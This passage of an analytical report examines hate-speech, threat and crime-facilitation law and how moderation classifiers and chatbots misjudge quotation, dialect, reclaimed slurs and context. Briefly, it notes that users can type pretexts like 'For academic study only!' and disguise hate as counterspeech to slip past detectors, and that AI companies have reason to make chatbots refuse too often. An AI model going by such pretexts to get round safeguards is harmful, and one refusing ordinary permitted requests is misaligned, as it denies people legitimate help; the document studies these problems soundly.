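In 2005, Doğu Perinçek, the chairman of the Turkish Workers' Party, said at three public events in Switzerland that the mass deportations and massacres of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915 onwards were not genocide, and called the allegation "an international lie". Swiss courts convicted him under a law against genocide denial. He too complained to the European Court, and the *Grand Chamber judgment in the case of Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) went in his favour. The vote was ten to seven, according to Voorhoof (2015) in *Case Law, Strasbourg*.

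In the full judgment, which the free law library BAILII publishes, the judges looked back over their earlier cases on hate speech and found that they had paid attention to three things:

- whether there was a tense political or social background
- whether the words, fairly read in context, called for violence or justified violence, hatred or intolerance
- how the speaker delivered them, and what harm they could do

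The earlier cases show how much delivery can matter. In one, a writer made his statements in poetry instead of the mass media, and this outweighed an armed conflict that might otherwise have justified punishing him. In another, the harm was reduced because the speaker was in a televised debate with people of different views. In a third, leaving leaflets in secondary-school pupils' lockers counted against the people who did it.

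The judges added that the interplay between the factors, rather than any single factor, had decided all these cases. A linear probe adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so it can reproduce such interplay only if the language model has already combined the relevant facts in its activations.

The judges in Perinçek's case relied largely on where and when he spoke. About ninety years had passed since the events, Switzerland had no direct link to them, and the judges saw no evidence of tension there that his speeches could have turned into serious friction between Turks and Armenians. They also noted that he was speaking as a politician to like-minded supporters, blamed "imperialists" for what had happened, and expressed no contempt for the victims.

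Several of the organisations that submitted arguments thought this view of context too narrow. Some pointed to hostility towards Armenians in Turkey, where the Turkish-Armenian journalist Hrant Dink was murdered in 2007. The human-rights federation FIDH argued that modern communications can give a statement a global impact, so the judges could not look at Switzerland alone. The judges replied that the Swiss courts had not relied on the situation in Turkey, and that the hostility there could hardly be a result of Perinçek's statements.

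That answer works for three speeches in Swiss halls, but less well for an online post that people in Lausanne and Istanbul can read at the same time. The service hosting the post has to decide which place's tensions to weigh.

The European Court has always presumed that Holocaust denial incites hatred, rather than weighing the context afresh in every case. It bases this presumption on the history of the countries where the cases arose: Austria, Belgium, France and Germany. Prosecutors therefore don't have to prove what a particular denier wanted, much as they didn't under Virginia's rule on burning crosses before Justice O'Connor called it a shortcut. The Court's presumption is narrower than Virginia's rule because it depends on a country's past as well as on the words, but this also makes it hard to extend. In *Sévane Garibian*, an interview in Agos, the newspaper that Dink had edited, Garibian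 asked what the Court's reasoning would mean for someone who denied the Rwandan genocide in Switzerland or Slovenia, where the law forbids the denial of any genocide.

### The airport joke

In January 2010 Paul Chambers, a 26-year-old finance supervisor, was due to fly from Robin Hood Airport in Doncaster to Belfast to see a woman he had met on Twitter. When bad weather closed the airport, Chambers tweeted that it had "a week and a bit" to sort itself out, "otherwise I am blowing the airport sky high!!"

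About 600 followers could read this, and there was no evidence that it alarmed any of them. Five days later an off-duty airport security manager searched Twitter for mentions of the airport and found the tweet. He couldn't tell whether it was a joke, so he passed it to his own manager, who graded it "non-credible" but sent it to the airport police because procedure required it. They did nothing except refer it to the South Yorkshire police, who arrested Chambers at work. One of the investigating officers noted no evidence of anything more than "a foolish comment". Prosecutors still charged him with sending a menacing message over a public network. Magistrates convicted him, and the Crown Court upheld the conviction, finding the tweet "menacing per se".

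In *Chambers v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2012), the England and Wales High Court cleared Chambers two and a half years after he tweeted about blowing up an airport. The judges reasoned that a message can't sensibly be called menacing if its actual or likely readers would brush it aside as a silly joke. Chambers had posted the tweet under his own name rather than sending it to the airport, and its language didn't sound like a serious warning. A terrorist is also unlikely to tell hundreds of people about a bomb a week in advance. The officials who dealt with the tweet had not treated it as urgent.

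The Crown Court had taken the airport's report to the police as a sign of alarm, but the High Court pointed out that the staff were only doing their duty. Anyone who treats a moderation system's flag as evidence of danger risks making the same mistake.

Some of these clues were in the tweet itself, such as the exclamation marks and the absurd deadline. But giving a detector more text would not necessarily have helped Chambers. About two hours earlier, he had told the woman in Belfast that he had decided to "resort to terrorism" if the airport closed. That message would have made a detector that responds to vocabulary more likely to flag him, even though a person reads it as part of the same joke.

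The High Court treated the silence of Chambers's readers as evidence that the tweet was harmless. In Jersild's case, the Danish government had warned against drawing that conclusion from a lack of complaints, because the people the Greenjackets insulted might not know enough Danish to complain or might fear violent reprisals. Both arguments are sound in their own setting, because followers who know a man's sense of humour have no reason to stay quiet about a real bomb threat, while a frightened minority does. A platform that relies on user reports to find harmful posts therefore needs to know whether a lack of reports means that a post is harmless or that the people it harms are unable or afraid to complain.

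The High Court didn't need to decide Chambers's state of mind, but it said briefly that the prosecution must show that the sender intended the message to be menacing or recognised a risk that it would frighten a reasonable member of the public. Someone who may have meant the message as a joke, even a bad one, is unlikely to have done either. The court's test is close to the recklessness standard that the US Supreme Court adopted eleven years later.

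### Inferring a state of mind at scale

Three levels of court spent two and a half years on one tweet. The Online Safety Act 2023 requires companies to make the same kind of judgement about posts on their platforms, often with software. Under section 192, a company must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, "including mental elements", and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence would succeed. The company must use all relevant information that is reasonably available to it. What is reasonably available depends partly on the company's size and on whether people, automated systems or both make the judgement.

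OSA Network's *Annex D illegal content judgements guidance* points out that an offence consists of behaviour linked to the content, not of the content alone. Under British law, an automated verdict should therefore cover the speaker's state of mind as well as the words.

Ofcom, the communications regulator, explains the standard in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026). "Reasonable grounds to infer" is a lower bar than the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt", and a user whose post meets it faces no criminal consequences as a result. The company doesn't have to tell the police either, except in cases of child sexual exploitation and abuse. The state of mind it has to infer is usually intent, recklessness, dishonesty or knowledge of some fact. Ofcom admits that in some cases no one will ever reach a firm conclusion about what a poster was thinking, and that companies won't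 get every judgement right.

Suppose a man writes "You're dead tomorrow" under a photograph of another man. If the company considers only the comment, it may well have reasonable grounds to infer a threat. But it has little reason to infer that he meant to frighten the other man if it can also see that the two have been teasing each other all week about a football match, and that the second man replied with a laughing face. Ofcom mentions jokes between friends and sarcastic threats as cases where context suggests that nobody has committed an offence.

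The guidance also deals with several situations that would confuse a detector that scores only wording:

- When someone shares another user's post, the company has to treat it as new content and, for most offences, consider the sharer's state of mind instead of the original author's.
- A video of a violent attack is not illegal merely because it shows a crime. What matters is whether the person who posted it committed an offence by doing so.
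- When a bot posts something, the relevant state of mind belongs to the person who controls the bot, or who presumably does. "Bots are not alive, so cannot commit offences," as Ofcom explains.
- A complaint can help to show that a message caused distress, but some users make malicious complaints to get a rival's posts removed.

The rule on sharing would have helped Jersild, since it separates the person who passes words on from the person who first said them.

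However, a company can avoid most of this work. Ofcom says a company need not judge illegality at all if its terms of service ban a wider range of content and it enforces them properly. It could comply by deleting everything that reads like a threat, including Chambers's tweet. The Act requires companies to have particular regard to freedom of expression, and Ofcom encourages them to consider how their choices affect users. But enforcing a broad ban is easier to automate than judging someone's intentions, so the law still leaves a lot of room for over-blocking.

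### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an Oversight Board that reviews some of its decisions to remove posts or leave them up. The Board borrows from human-rights law, though it is not a court. In a case about statements concerning men, it applied the Rabat Plan and concluded that the statements did not incite violence, hatred or discrimination against men, according to a summary on CYRILLA, a database of law on digital rights. The summary's author expected the decision to make it safer for women to speak about their struggles.

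In September 2024, Meta's Oversight Board upheld the company's decision to leave up several posts containing the slogan "From the River to the Sea" (Columbia Global Freedom of Expression, *Posts That Include From the River to the Sea*, 2024). Some people hear the slogan as a call for Palestinian freedom and others as a call to destroy Israel, so a rule based only on the phrase would have to apply one meaning to every post.

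The Oversight Board has also found Meta too lenient. During the riots in Britain in summer 2024, Meta left up three Facebook posts that supported the rioters. In *Posts Supporting UK Riots* (2025), the Board overturned all three decisions because each post had created a risk of "likely and imminent harm" at a time of "contagious anger and growing violence". Those reasons correspond to Rabat's sixth and first parts, likelihood and context. A detector would have needed information about what was happening in the streets that week. The Board published its decision the following April, too late for removing the posts to prevent harm during the riots.

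Members of the Oversight Board don't always agree, even with months to think. In two cases from Poland and Germany, a majority decided that Meta should take down anti-migrant posts, partly because of the inflamed atmosphere around an election. Extensive minority opinions accompanied these decisions, according to the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*.

### Vague terms, uneven use and lower thresholds

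The experts at Rabat found that countries' definitions of incitement varied widely and were often vague, and that broader definitions left more room for arbitrary use. Their own test only partly solves this problem. The *One-pager* defines hatred as "intense and irrational emotions" of enmity and detestation towards a group, and two conscientious judges, or two people labelling examples for a detector, could easily disagree about whether a post expresses them.

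Uneven enforcement is a worse problem, because better definitions would not necessarily fix it. OHCHR describes an apparently pervasive pattern in which authorities fail to prosecute real incitement while using vague incitement laws to persecute minorities. A six-part test can limit how judges rule but not whom the police arrest. Judges also disagree when they apply contextual tests, as the votes of twelve to seven and ten to seven show.

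Many Americans would object that these laws punish too much speech to begin with. Denmark's statute covered speech that insulted or degraded a group, even if no crime was likely to follow. *Brandenburg* would almost certainly have protected the Greenjackets' remarks about race. Switzerland punished the denial of any genocide, whether or not it was likely to lead to violence or hatred. Rabat is more demanding than either law, but the harm can still be discrimination or hostility, whereas *Brandenburg* requires imminent lawless action.

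The dissenting judges in Jersild's case give the best defence of the lower threshold. If the harm lies in telling people on national television that they are not human, it is complete when the programme ends, and a rule that requires a riot would miss it. The drawback is that courts must then judge how contemptuous the speech was, with less evidence than a riot would leave.

This disagreement affects what a company with users in many countries should count as a detector error. A tirade like the Greenjackets' could be a crime in Denmark but protected speech in the United States, so even a detector with information about the speaker, the audience and the intent would still need to be told which country's rule to apply.

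## When does the law punish giving someone instructions?

Most people who try to misuse a chatbot want help with something, such as breaking into a network, so the closest legal comparison is speech that helps someone commit a crime, rather than threats or incitement. American courts usually treat such speech under the ordinary law of accomplices, called aiding and abetting, and the First Amendment seldom protects it. For example, a lookout who warns burglars that somebody is coming is their accomplice, even though he only spoke.

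*Brandenburg*'s imminence requirement does not apply to this kind of help. In a 1997 report to Congress, the Department of Justice gave the example of someone who teaches another person in October to cheat on a tax return due in April, and the six-month gap does not excuse the teacher. The Department reasoned that advocacy needs strong protection because it is usually close to politics and its danger is often remote, which is rarely true of deliberately helping a particular person commit a crime.

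The Department also imagined a professor of architecture with the blueprint of a bank. He may show it to his students, but if he gives it to robbers to help them rob the bank, and they do, he is their accomplice, even if he copied it from a publicly available textbook. Public availability matters more when a government tries to ban publication altogether. The Department thought courts would almost certainly not let Congress ban bomb-making manuals while encyclopaedias carried similar information.

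### A manual and its publisher's admission

A publisher is harder to judge, because it usually knows nothing about the criminal who buys its book. In January 1992 James Perry of Detroit ordered a manual for contract killers from Paladin Enterprises, a mail-order publisher. In March 1993, working for Lawrence Horn, he murdered Horn's ex-wife, their disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following a number of the book's instructions. The victims' families sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders.

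Paladin wanted a ruling that the First Amendment protected it regardless of its intent. It signed a stipulation, a statement of facts that both sides accept, for the purposes of that motion only. Paladin conceded that it had aimed its marketing at criminals, among others, and that it had known and intended that criminals would use the book to plan and carry out contract killings. The trial judge ruled for Paladin on the ground that the book "merely advocates or teaches murder" without inciting it, according to MTSU's encyclopedia. The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, reversed that ruling in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises, Inc.* (1997) and sent the case back for trial.

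Without the stipulation, Paladin would have had a respectable defence. It had sold about 13,000 copies and did not know that Perry or Horn was planning a crime. The families had conceded that it also marketed its books to crime writers, police officers, criminologists and people who fantasise about crime but never commit any. The judges accepted that the First Amendment might protect a publisher who merely foresaw or knew that somebody could misuse its information, since anyone who publishes for a large audience is in that position. Paladin argued that it had "intended" criminal use only in the sense of knowing that some buyers were criminals, but the judges held it to the stipulation it had signed.

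The judges added that a jury could have found intent even without the stipulation. The book stated its purpose and encouraged readers to kill. Its marketing seemed aimed at would-be killers, and the judges could see no genuine lawful use for it. The catalogue's label, "For academic study only!", did not help Paladin, because the judges thought it was there to titillate. Chatbot users can type the same words, and a detector that treats them as a sign of innocence would make a mistake the judges avoided by reading the rest of the book.

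The decision is narrow. The Fourth Circuit expected such outside evidence of intent "in only the rarest case" and assumed that news reporting, however explicit, could never lead to this kind of liability. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book, so no jury decided whether the other evidence would have been enough.

### Teaching about explosives

After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a ban on teaching people to make explosives if the teacher "intends or knows" that someone will use the lesson for a crime. The Department of Justice saw two problems with the word "knows". Knowing that something will happen usually means being practically certain of it, which is hard to prove about a crime that may never take place. But a looser reading could cover almost every publisher of such information, since any of them can foresee that some reader will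 misuse it.

The Department therefore suggested asking what the teacher knows about the recipient's present plans. Congress adopted this idea in 1999 in a federal statute, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p). As the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003) explains, the statute covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Doing so is a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years, in two situations:

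- the teacher **intends** that somebody use the information for a federal crime of violence
- the teacher **knows** that the particular recipient intends to use it for one

The first can apply to a website that addresses strangers. The second requires a particular recipient, but the teacher need not want the crime to happen. The Department thought the teacher's awareness of a "high probability" that the recipient has a criminal plan should be enough. That is more demanding than *Counterman*'s recklessness standard, under which a substantial risk is enough.

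The Department also considered a looser rule, under which someone who taught a technique would be guilty if there was "reasonable cause to believe" that the recipient would misuse it. It warned that this rule might lead publishers to stop publishing if they knew of a few suspicious people in their audience. Under the rule it preferred, a bookseller must turn away a customer who says he is planning a bombing but can keep selling the same book to everyone else.

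*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, 2013), from an American law textbook, includes a question for students about a man who teaches another to make an explosive device while they are clearing tree stumps from a field. The pupil later makes one to injure somebody. Section 842(p) would apply to the teacher only if, when he gave the lesson, he intended a violent crime or knew that his pupil did.

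### The listener can make a harmless lesson criminal

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), American campaigners wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and how to petition the United Nations. The US government had designated the PKK a foreign terrorist organisation, and federal law forbids giving such a group "material support", which includes training and expert advice.

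The Supreme Court ruled against the campaigners by six votes to three. Under the statute, their help was a crime if they knew that the group was on the list or engaged in terrorism, even if they wanted to reduce violence. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a violent group could use negotiations to buy time, and that outside help could give it legitimacy and free its resources for attacks. People could still speak in the PKK's favour, as long as they did not work under its direction or in coordination with it. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have required the government to prove that the campaigners knew or intended that their help would further terrorism.

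Breyer had a point about how far the majority's reasoning could go, since almost any useful skill frees up somebody's time. But the ruling is a good test for harm detectors because it reverses the usual problem. A detector that judged the training by its topic would pass a lesson on petitioning the UN, even though American law prohibited that lesson because of who was being taught.

The outcome of *United States v. Hansen* (2023) depended on the speaker's purpose. Helaman Hansen took nearly two million dollars from noncitizens by promising them American citizenship through adult adoption, a route that did not exist. A jury convicted him under a law against "encouraging or inducing" noncitizens to enter or stay in the country illegally. A federal appeals court struck the law down because its ordinary meaning was broad enough to cover a grandmother who tells her undocumented grandson she hopes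 he will stay.

Four days before it decided *Counterman*, the Supreme Court reinstated the law by seven votes to two. Justice Barrett read "encourages or induces" as criminal lawyers use the words, to mean soliciting a crime or helping with one, both of which require intent to bring about a particular illegal act. Under that reading, the law does not cover the grandmother. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected in dissent that the majority had rewritten the statute to save it, and she worried that people who read its actual words would keep quiet. But all nine justices treated a ban on encouragement that ignored the speaker's purpose as a constitutional problem.

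### When the reader is the suspect

Unlike the American rules discussed so far, which apply to the person who gives the information, section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* (2000) applies to the person who gets it. The section makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "of a kind likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. The *Counter-Terrorism and Border Security Act 2019* (2019) extended the offence to viewing such material online. The prosecution does not have to prove that the reader had a terrorist purpose.

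This is about as close as any of these laws comes to punishing people for a topic. Context matters because a reader with a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty. Since 2019, the *Terrorism Act 2000* has listed journalism, academic research, and having no reason to believe that the document contained such information as examples. The list isn't exhaustive, so a novelist or a worried parent can offer a different excuse. Under section 118 of the Act, once a defendant produces enough evidence to raise the excuse, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

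In *R v G* (2009), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, limited both the offence and the excuse. The information must by its nature be designed to give practical help to terrorists, so a train timetable doesn't count even if a bomber uses one. One defendant, a prisoner with schizophrenia, said he had collected material about explosives to provoke prison staff. The judges accepted that this might be true but held that it was not a reasonable excuse. A reader can therefore commit the offence even if nobody is planning violence. By contrast, the American statute on explosives applies to a teacher only if he intends a violent crime or knows that his pupil intends one.

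Section 58 resembles a detector that flags by topic and then lets the user explain. In court, a journalist can support the explanation with an editor's testimony and a history of published work. A chatbot usually gets only a typed claim, so this design works much less well for chatbots unless the company can check the claim.

### Volokh's test and a reply

Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks courts and legislatures rely too much on the speaker's purpose. In *Crime-Facilitating Speech*, he imagines a retired burglar whose friend asks how to disable an alarm. The retired burglar tells him to give up the plan and refuses a share of the proceeds, but explains anyway out of friendship. He does not want the burglary to happen, yet his advice helps the friend as much as an eager accomplice's would. Volokh would treat the retired burglar and the accomplice alike because both know what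 the listener will do with the information.

Purpose is also hard to prove when someone publishes instructions to the public, and a jury that has to guess may punish people whose views it dislikes. Even if the jury guesses correctly, the instructions may stay available. After Paladin withdrew its manual, Volokh found copies online, many of them apparently posted by people who only wanted to oppose censorship. A law against intentionally helping with crime does not cover those people, although a killer could learn as much from their copies as from Paladin's.

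Volokh would instead remove constitutional protection from speech that substantially helps crime in three cases:

1. The speaker tells a few people who, as the speaker knows, are likely to use the information for a crime.
2. The information has virtually no lawful use, even when published widely. Other people's computer passwords are an example.
3. It could help to cause extraordinary harm, such as a nuclear or biological attack.

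He is confident about the first and more tentative about the others. On this view, the half of § 842(p) that covers a known recipient is constitutional and the half that covers intent is not, although a website operator had pleaded guilty under the intent half in 2002. In a later blog post, *Attorney General Nominee Eric Holder, the First Amendment, and Crime-Facilitating Speech*, he accepted that there were plausible arguments that the intent half is constitutional too.

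*Does My Academic's Heart Good* (Volokh, 2005) quotes a reply by Steven Gey, another law professor, who largely agreed with the proposal but pointed out that how much speech it protected would depend on how narrowly courts read the second and third exceptions. Paladin's manual shows how serious this problem is. The Fourth Circuit thought a jury could find that the manual had no genuine use except to help murderers, while Volokh thinks most of its readers were probably just curious or wanted a vicarious thrill. If judges and scholars who have studied the same book disagree about whether it has a lawful use, people labelling thousands of chatbot requests will disagree too.

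There is also an objection to the first exception, the one Volokh trusts most. Kent Greenawalt, a legal philosopher whom the Department of Justice quotes at length, thought that forbidding people to give information they want a criminal to use was a small burden, but that making people with no such wish "keep their mouths shut" was more serious. People who doubt that a jury will judge probabilities well may refuse to answer even when the risk is modest. An AI company that fears blame for its chatbot's answers has the same reason to refuse too often.

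### One lesson, three listeners

Suppose a chemistry lecturer explains, at first-year university level, why some compounds are unstable. She gives the same explanation, word for word, on three occasions.

A chemistry teacher who gives a lesson to a class of forty can foresee that one of them may someday misuse it, but foreseeing this does not make the lesson a crime under § 842(p). It would be different if she were teaching the class to prepare its members for an attack.

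On Tuesday a stranger emails her to ask for the same explanation, without giving a reason, and she answers. She has committed no crime, even if he is planning one, because she has no criminal purpose and doesn't know about his. Under the "reasonable cause" rule that the Department advised against, a prosecutor could have asked whether something in the email should have made her suspicious.

On Wednesday a man tells her that he is going to blow up his former employer's office, and asks for the explanation. If she believes him and answers, she may be guilty, assuming that his plan is a federal crime of violence. It is no defence that she hopes he will drop the idea, or that he never acts on it. She also can't rely on how basic the lesson was, because the statute covers information that pertains even "in part" to making an explosive. If he is obviously joking, however, she lacks the knowledge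 the statute requires, because he doesn't intend a crime. Whatever she tells him, she can still lawfully give the lecture again on Thursday.

A detector that receives the request as well as the lesson has a good chance of catching Wednesday's lesson, since the man has stated his plan. The law on instructions suits chatbots best in this situation because it depends on what the teacher knows about the recipient, and much of a chatbot's information about the recipient comes from what he has typed. The statute does not specify whether a company "knows" something that a user has told its software and no employee has read. The law also suggests refusing only the man who announced a plan and continuing to answer chemistry questions from everyone else.

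In a few extreme cases, the topic alone can justify a restriction. Volokh's third exception would let a government restrict some information because of the harm it could do, whoever asks for it, and Anthropic's rule against help with the most tightly controlled chemicals follows similar reasoning. For most other subjects, the topic is at most a reason to ask about the purpose, the recipient or any excuse.

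Tuesday's stranger remains a problem for any detector because he has given it no context. Criminal law can tolerate that uncertainty better than a company can, because the police can still arrest him if he goes on to prepare an attack. The company has to decide whether to answer based on his question alone.

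## How do detectors that read only text misjudge quotation, dialect and counterspeech?

Social media companies used text classifiers to find hateful posts long before researchers attached probes to language models, so the classifiers' errors are well studied. Most researchers in this area call a post hateful if it attacks people for their race, religion, sex or a similar characteristic, whether or not a court could punish it. Many platforms are now replacing the older classifiers with language models that apply a written policy, which has reduced some errors much more than others.

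### Quoting abuse to condemn it

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. People who write counterspeech, or arguments against hateful posts, often have to mention the claims they reject. For example, one reply opens with "The charge that Jews are born greedy" and then traces the charge to medieval stereotypes.

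In 2020 the standard detectors handled such replies badly. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) sorted 3,728 short test cases into 29 tests, 18 with hateful sentences and 11 with harmless ones that look similar. Perspective, a Google scoring service that many platforms used, wrongly flagged 82% of sentences like "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting" and 96% of sentences like "No Muslim deserves to die". SiftNinja, a rival product, correctly left about 80% of the counterspeech unflagged, but it flagged very little of anything and caught fewer than 5% of direct threats.

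Language models misjudge counterspeech less often. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that GPT-4 labelled 8.9% of counterspeech as hateful, while Perspective's score for attacks on identity flagged 21%. They also asked GPT-4 whether each text used the hateful words or only mentioned them, and it mistook 20% of the mentions for uses. Across hate and misinformation together, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies it had misread in this way and 4.5% of the others. This suggests that the same confusion causes both errors, although some replies may simply be harder to interpret.

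GPT-4 wrongly flagged replies to misinformation more often when they contained quotation marks (25%) than when they did not (9.8%), perhaps because people quote the worst language word for word.

A longer prompt helped. When Gligorić and colleagues explained the distinction to GPT-4, gave it examples and told it to reason step by step, it flagged only 1.6% of the counterspeech as hateful. The share of hateful posts it caught fell slightly, from 80% to 77.6%. The researchers warn that people could disguise hateful posts as counterspeech to exploit this distinction. Still, a better prompt can fix much of this error because the writer's objection to the quoted words is usually in the text.

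### Harmless identity terms and reclaimed slurs

If the word "gay" appears in 90 abusive comments in a classifier's training data and only 10 harmless ones, the classifier can do well on that data by treating the word as a sign of abuse. It will then flag a man who mentions that he is gay. HateCheck tested two research classifiers, one of which correctly classified only 21% of neutral sentences like "We are a group of Muslims". Perspective correctly classified 84% of them, but only 54% of positive sentences like "I love Muslims".

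Detectors find it harder to classify reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group have adopted for themselves, as in "We fought hard for queer rights." On the HateCheck test set, Perspective correctly classified 28% of reclaimed slurs, compared with 98% of harmless swearing. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, suggest that this is because harmless training text contains plenty of swearing but few slurs used in solidarity.

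Newer detectors have not solved this problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested four moderation systems and four general-purpose language models, mostly from 2024, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers measured how well the detectors agreed with these judgments using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The detectors scored between −0.10 and 0.30 across all three slurs, and nearly every score was negative for the slur that Black communities have reclaimed.

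The moderation system WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. The test was somewhat unfair, because WildGuard's developers built it to screen conversations with chatbots, not free-standing posts. But a platform that used it to remove posts would silence all of these speakers.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt improved GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 worse. Google's ShieldGemma improved after Chance and Chang added a sentence saying that reclaimed language does not violate the policy. Its average score fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang interpret this as a general lowering of scores rather than better judgement, but scores for reclaimed uses fell about twice as far, so the sentence may have helped the model a little to tell the two apart.

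The community members had also answered a question that began, "Suppose the author is in-group." A detector that receives only the post is not given the author's group membership. Unlike a writer's objection to a quotation, this fact may not appear in the text, and better definitions can't supply it.

### When the annotators misread a dialect

A classifier can also learn its annotators' misunderstandings. One HateCheck sentence, in African American English, affectionately calls the speaker's friends the "Closest thing to family I got for real". It also contains a reclaimed slur, and an annotator who doesn't know the dialect may notice little besides the slur.

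*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that markers of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Models trained on those datasets labelled tweets in the dialect as offensive up to twice as often as other tweets, according to Sabadin and colleagues' summary. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. At least part of the error was therefore already in the training labels.

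In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

This bias against dialect has also lasted. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested toxic-bert, a widely used open classifier, and found that on average it scored African American English 1.8 times higher than standard American English for toxicity and 8.8 times higher for "identity hate". Because these are averages, the number of posts a platform would wrongly remove depends on its threshold. But a platform that applies one threshold to everybody will treat speakers of the two dialects differently.

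Training a language model to avoid open prejudice may not remove this bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave positive or bland descriptions of African Americans when the text stated their race. When only the dialect suggested their race, the models' associations were disproportionately negative.

### Hostility without a suspicious word

The same reliance on vocabulary also makes detectors miss harmful text. In HateCheck, the two research classifiers missed 29% and 39% of sentences that insult a group indirectly, for example by saying that its members "belong in a zoo", while Perspective missed 15%.

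Some harmful messages contain no insult. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats". An adult stranger might send this to a 13-year-old he is grooming for abuse, and her older sister might send it while planning a surprise present. They argue that detectors should look for what a message does, such as asking for secrecy or demanding money, because these acts are similar in every language while the words differ. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't separate these two messages, since both ask for secrecy. A detector would still have to know who sent each one, or at least what else they had written.

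Two of these three researchers work for Tuteliq, a vendor in this field, and they have not yet tested whether a detector built on their principle would do better. They tested five existing open systems, including two recent multilingual ones, on hateful sentences and harmless sentences that resemble them in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two apart. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but stayed close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Roman alphabet.

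### A day of tweets

Test sentences can isolate one kind of error, but they don't show how often it occurs in practice. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) sampled tweets from nearly everything posted publicly on Twitter during 24 hours in September 2022. Three native speakers labelled each of 540,000 tweets in eight languages as hateful, offensive or neutral. Offensive tweets were abusive or profane but did not attack a protected group, so Twitter's hate speech policy allowed them. On average, 0.29% of the tweets in a language were hateful.

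The researchers tested Perspective and up to five popular open classifiers per language, and kept the best for each language. They measured performance by average precision, which is the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, averaged as the threshold is lowered to catch more hateful tweets. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random scoring would get about 0.003, the share of all tweets that were hateful. Perspective did best in all eight languages, scoring 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. This is much better than guessing but not good enough for automatic removal, because no threshold caught most hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones.

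GPT-5.1 had the same problem. The researchers gave it a definition of hate speech and asked for a yes or no on each tweet separately. It caught a large share of the hateful tweets, but most of what it flagged was not hateful. The researchers told it not to flag profanity and political attacks but did not mention quotation, so the fix that worked for GPT-4 might have helped here too. A newer model might also do better. But some of the difficulty is in the task itself, since even the trained annotators agreed with each other only moderately.

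Offensive tweets that attacked no protected group made up 38% of the tweets with the highest hate scores. Most of the other errors were tweets that quoted hate or that depended on context or spelling. Even extreme phrases were unreliable. The researchers searched all 375 million tweets for nine phrases that openly call for killing members of a group, such as "exterminate muslims". They read all 90 matches and counted only five as real calls for violence.

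Test sentences can make detectors look more precise than they are on real posts. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study from the same project, found that detectors with an average precision of 87.2% on HateCheck scored 9.4% on random tweets. Hateful posts are rarer among random tweets, which explains part of the drop but still leaves a large gap. More than two-thirds of HateCheck's sentences are hateful, so even random scores would get about 69% precision there.

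Perspective and the open classifiers were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets scored in the top 3.2%. On these averages, 100,000 tweets would include 290 hateful ones, and a moderator who read the 3,200 highest-scoring tweets would find about 145 of those, or one in every 22 tweets read. Tonneau and colleagues therefore recommend using detectors to select what people review and leaving the decisions to people. This suits a platform, which can leave a post up until a moderator has read it, but a chatbot has to answer within seconds.

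### Why the previous message may not help much

In some experiments, giving a detector the previous message as well as the post has helped less than researchers expected.

The labels may be wrong if annotators didn't see the context. Suppose someone asks, "Should we throw out all the Muslims?" and someone else replies, "Yes, every one." An annotator who sees only the reply will probably label it harmless. If a detector also reads the question and correctly flags the reply, the experiment counts this as an error.

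The previous message may also matter for only a few posts. If it changes the correct answer for five posts in a hundred, using it perfectly improves a detector's accuracy by at most five percentage points, and the extra text may cause errors on the other 95. Such errors are especially likely with counterspeech, where the previous message is often full of abuse. Including that abuse in the input makes a detector that relies on vocabulary more likely to flag the person objecting to it.

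Finally, the missing fact may not be in the previous message. Knowing what came before a reclaimed slur often doesn't reveal who is speaking.

Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*. They think most such experiments treat context as a clue to a label the text already has, when context is part of what makes a message harmful. If they are right, researchers need different labels as well as longer inputs.

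### Turning law into labels

One way to get better labels is to take them from the law. Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues (2022), in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech*, used a 2008 EU law that requires member states to punish public incitement to hatred or violence against certain groups. They broke it down into questions that people without legal training could answer:

1. Does the post refer to a group, or to a person as a member of one?
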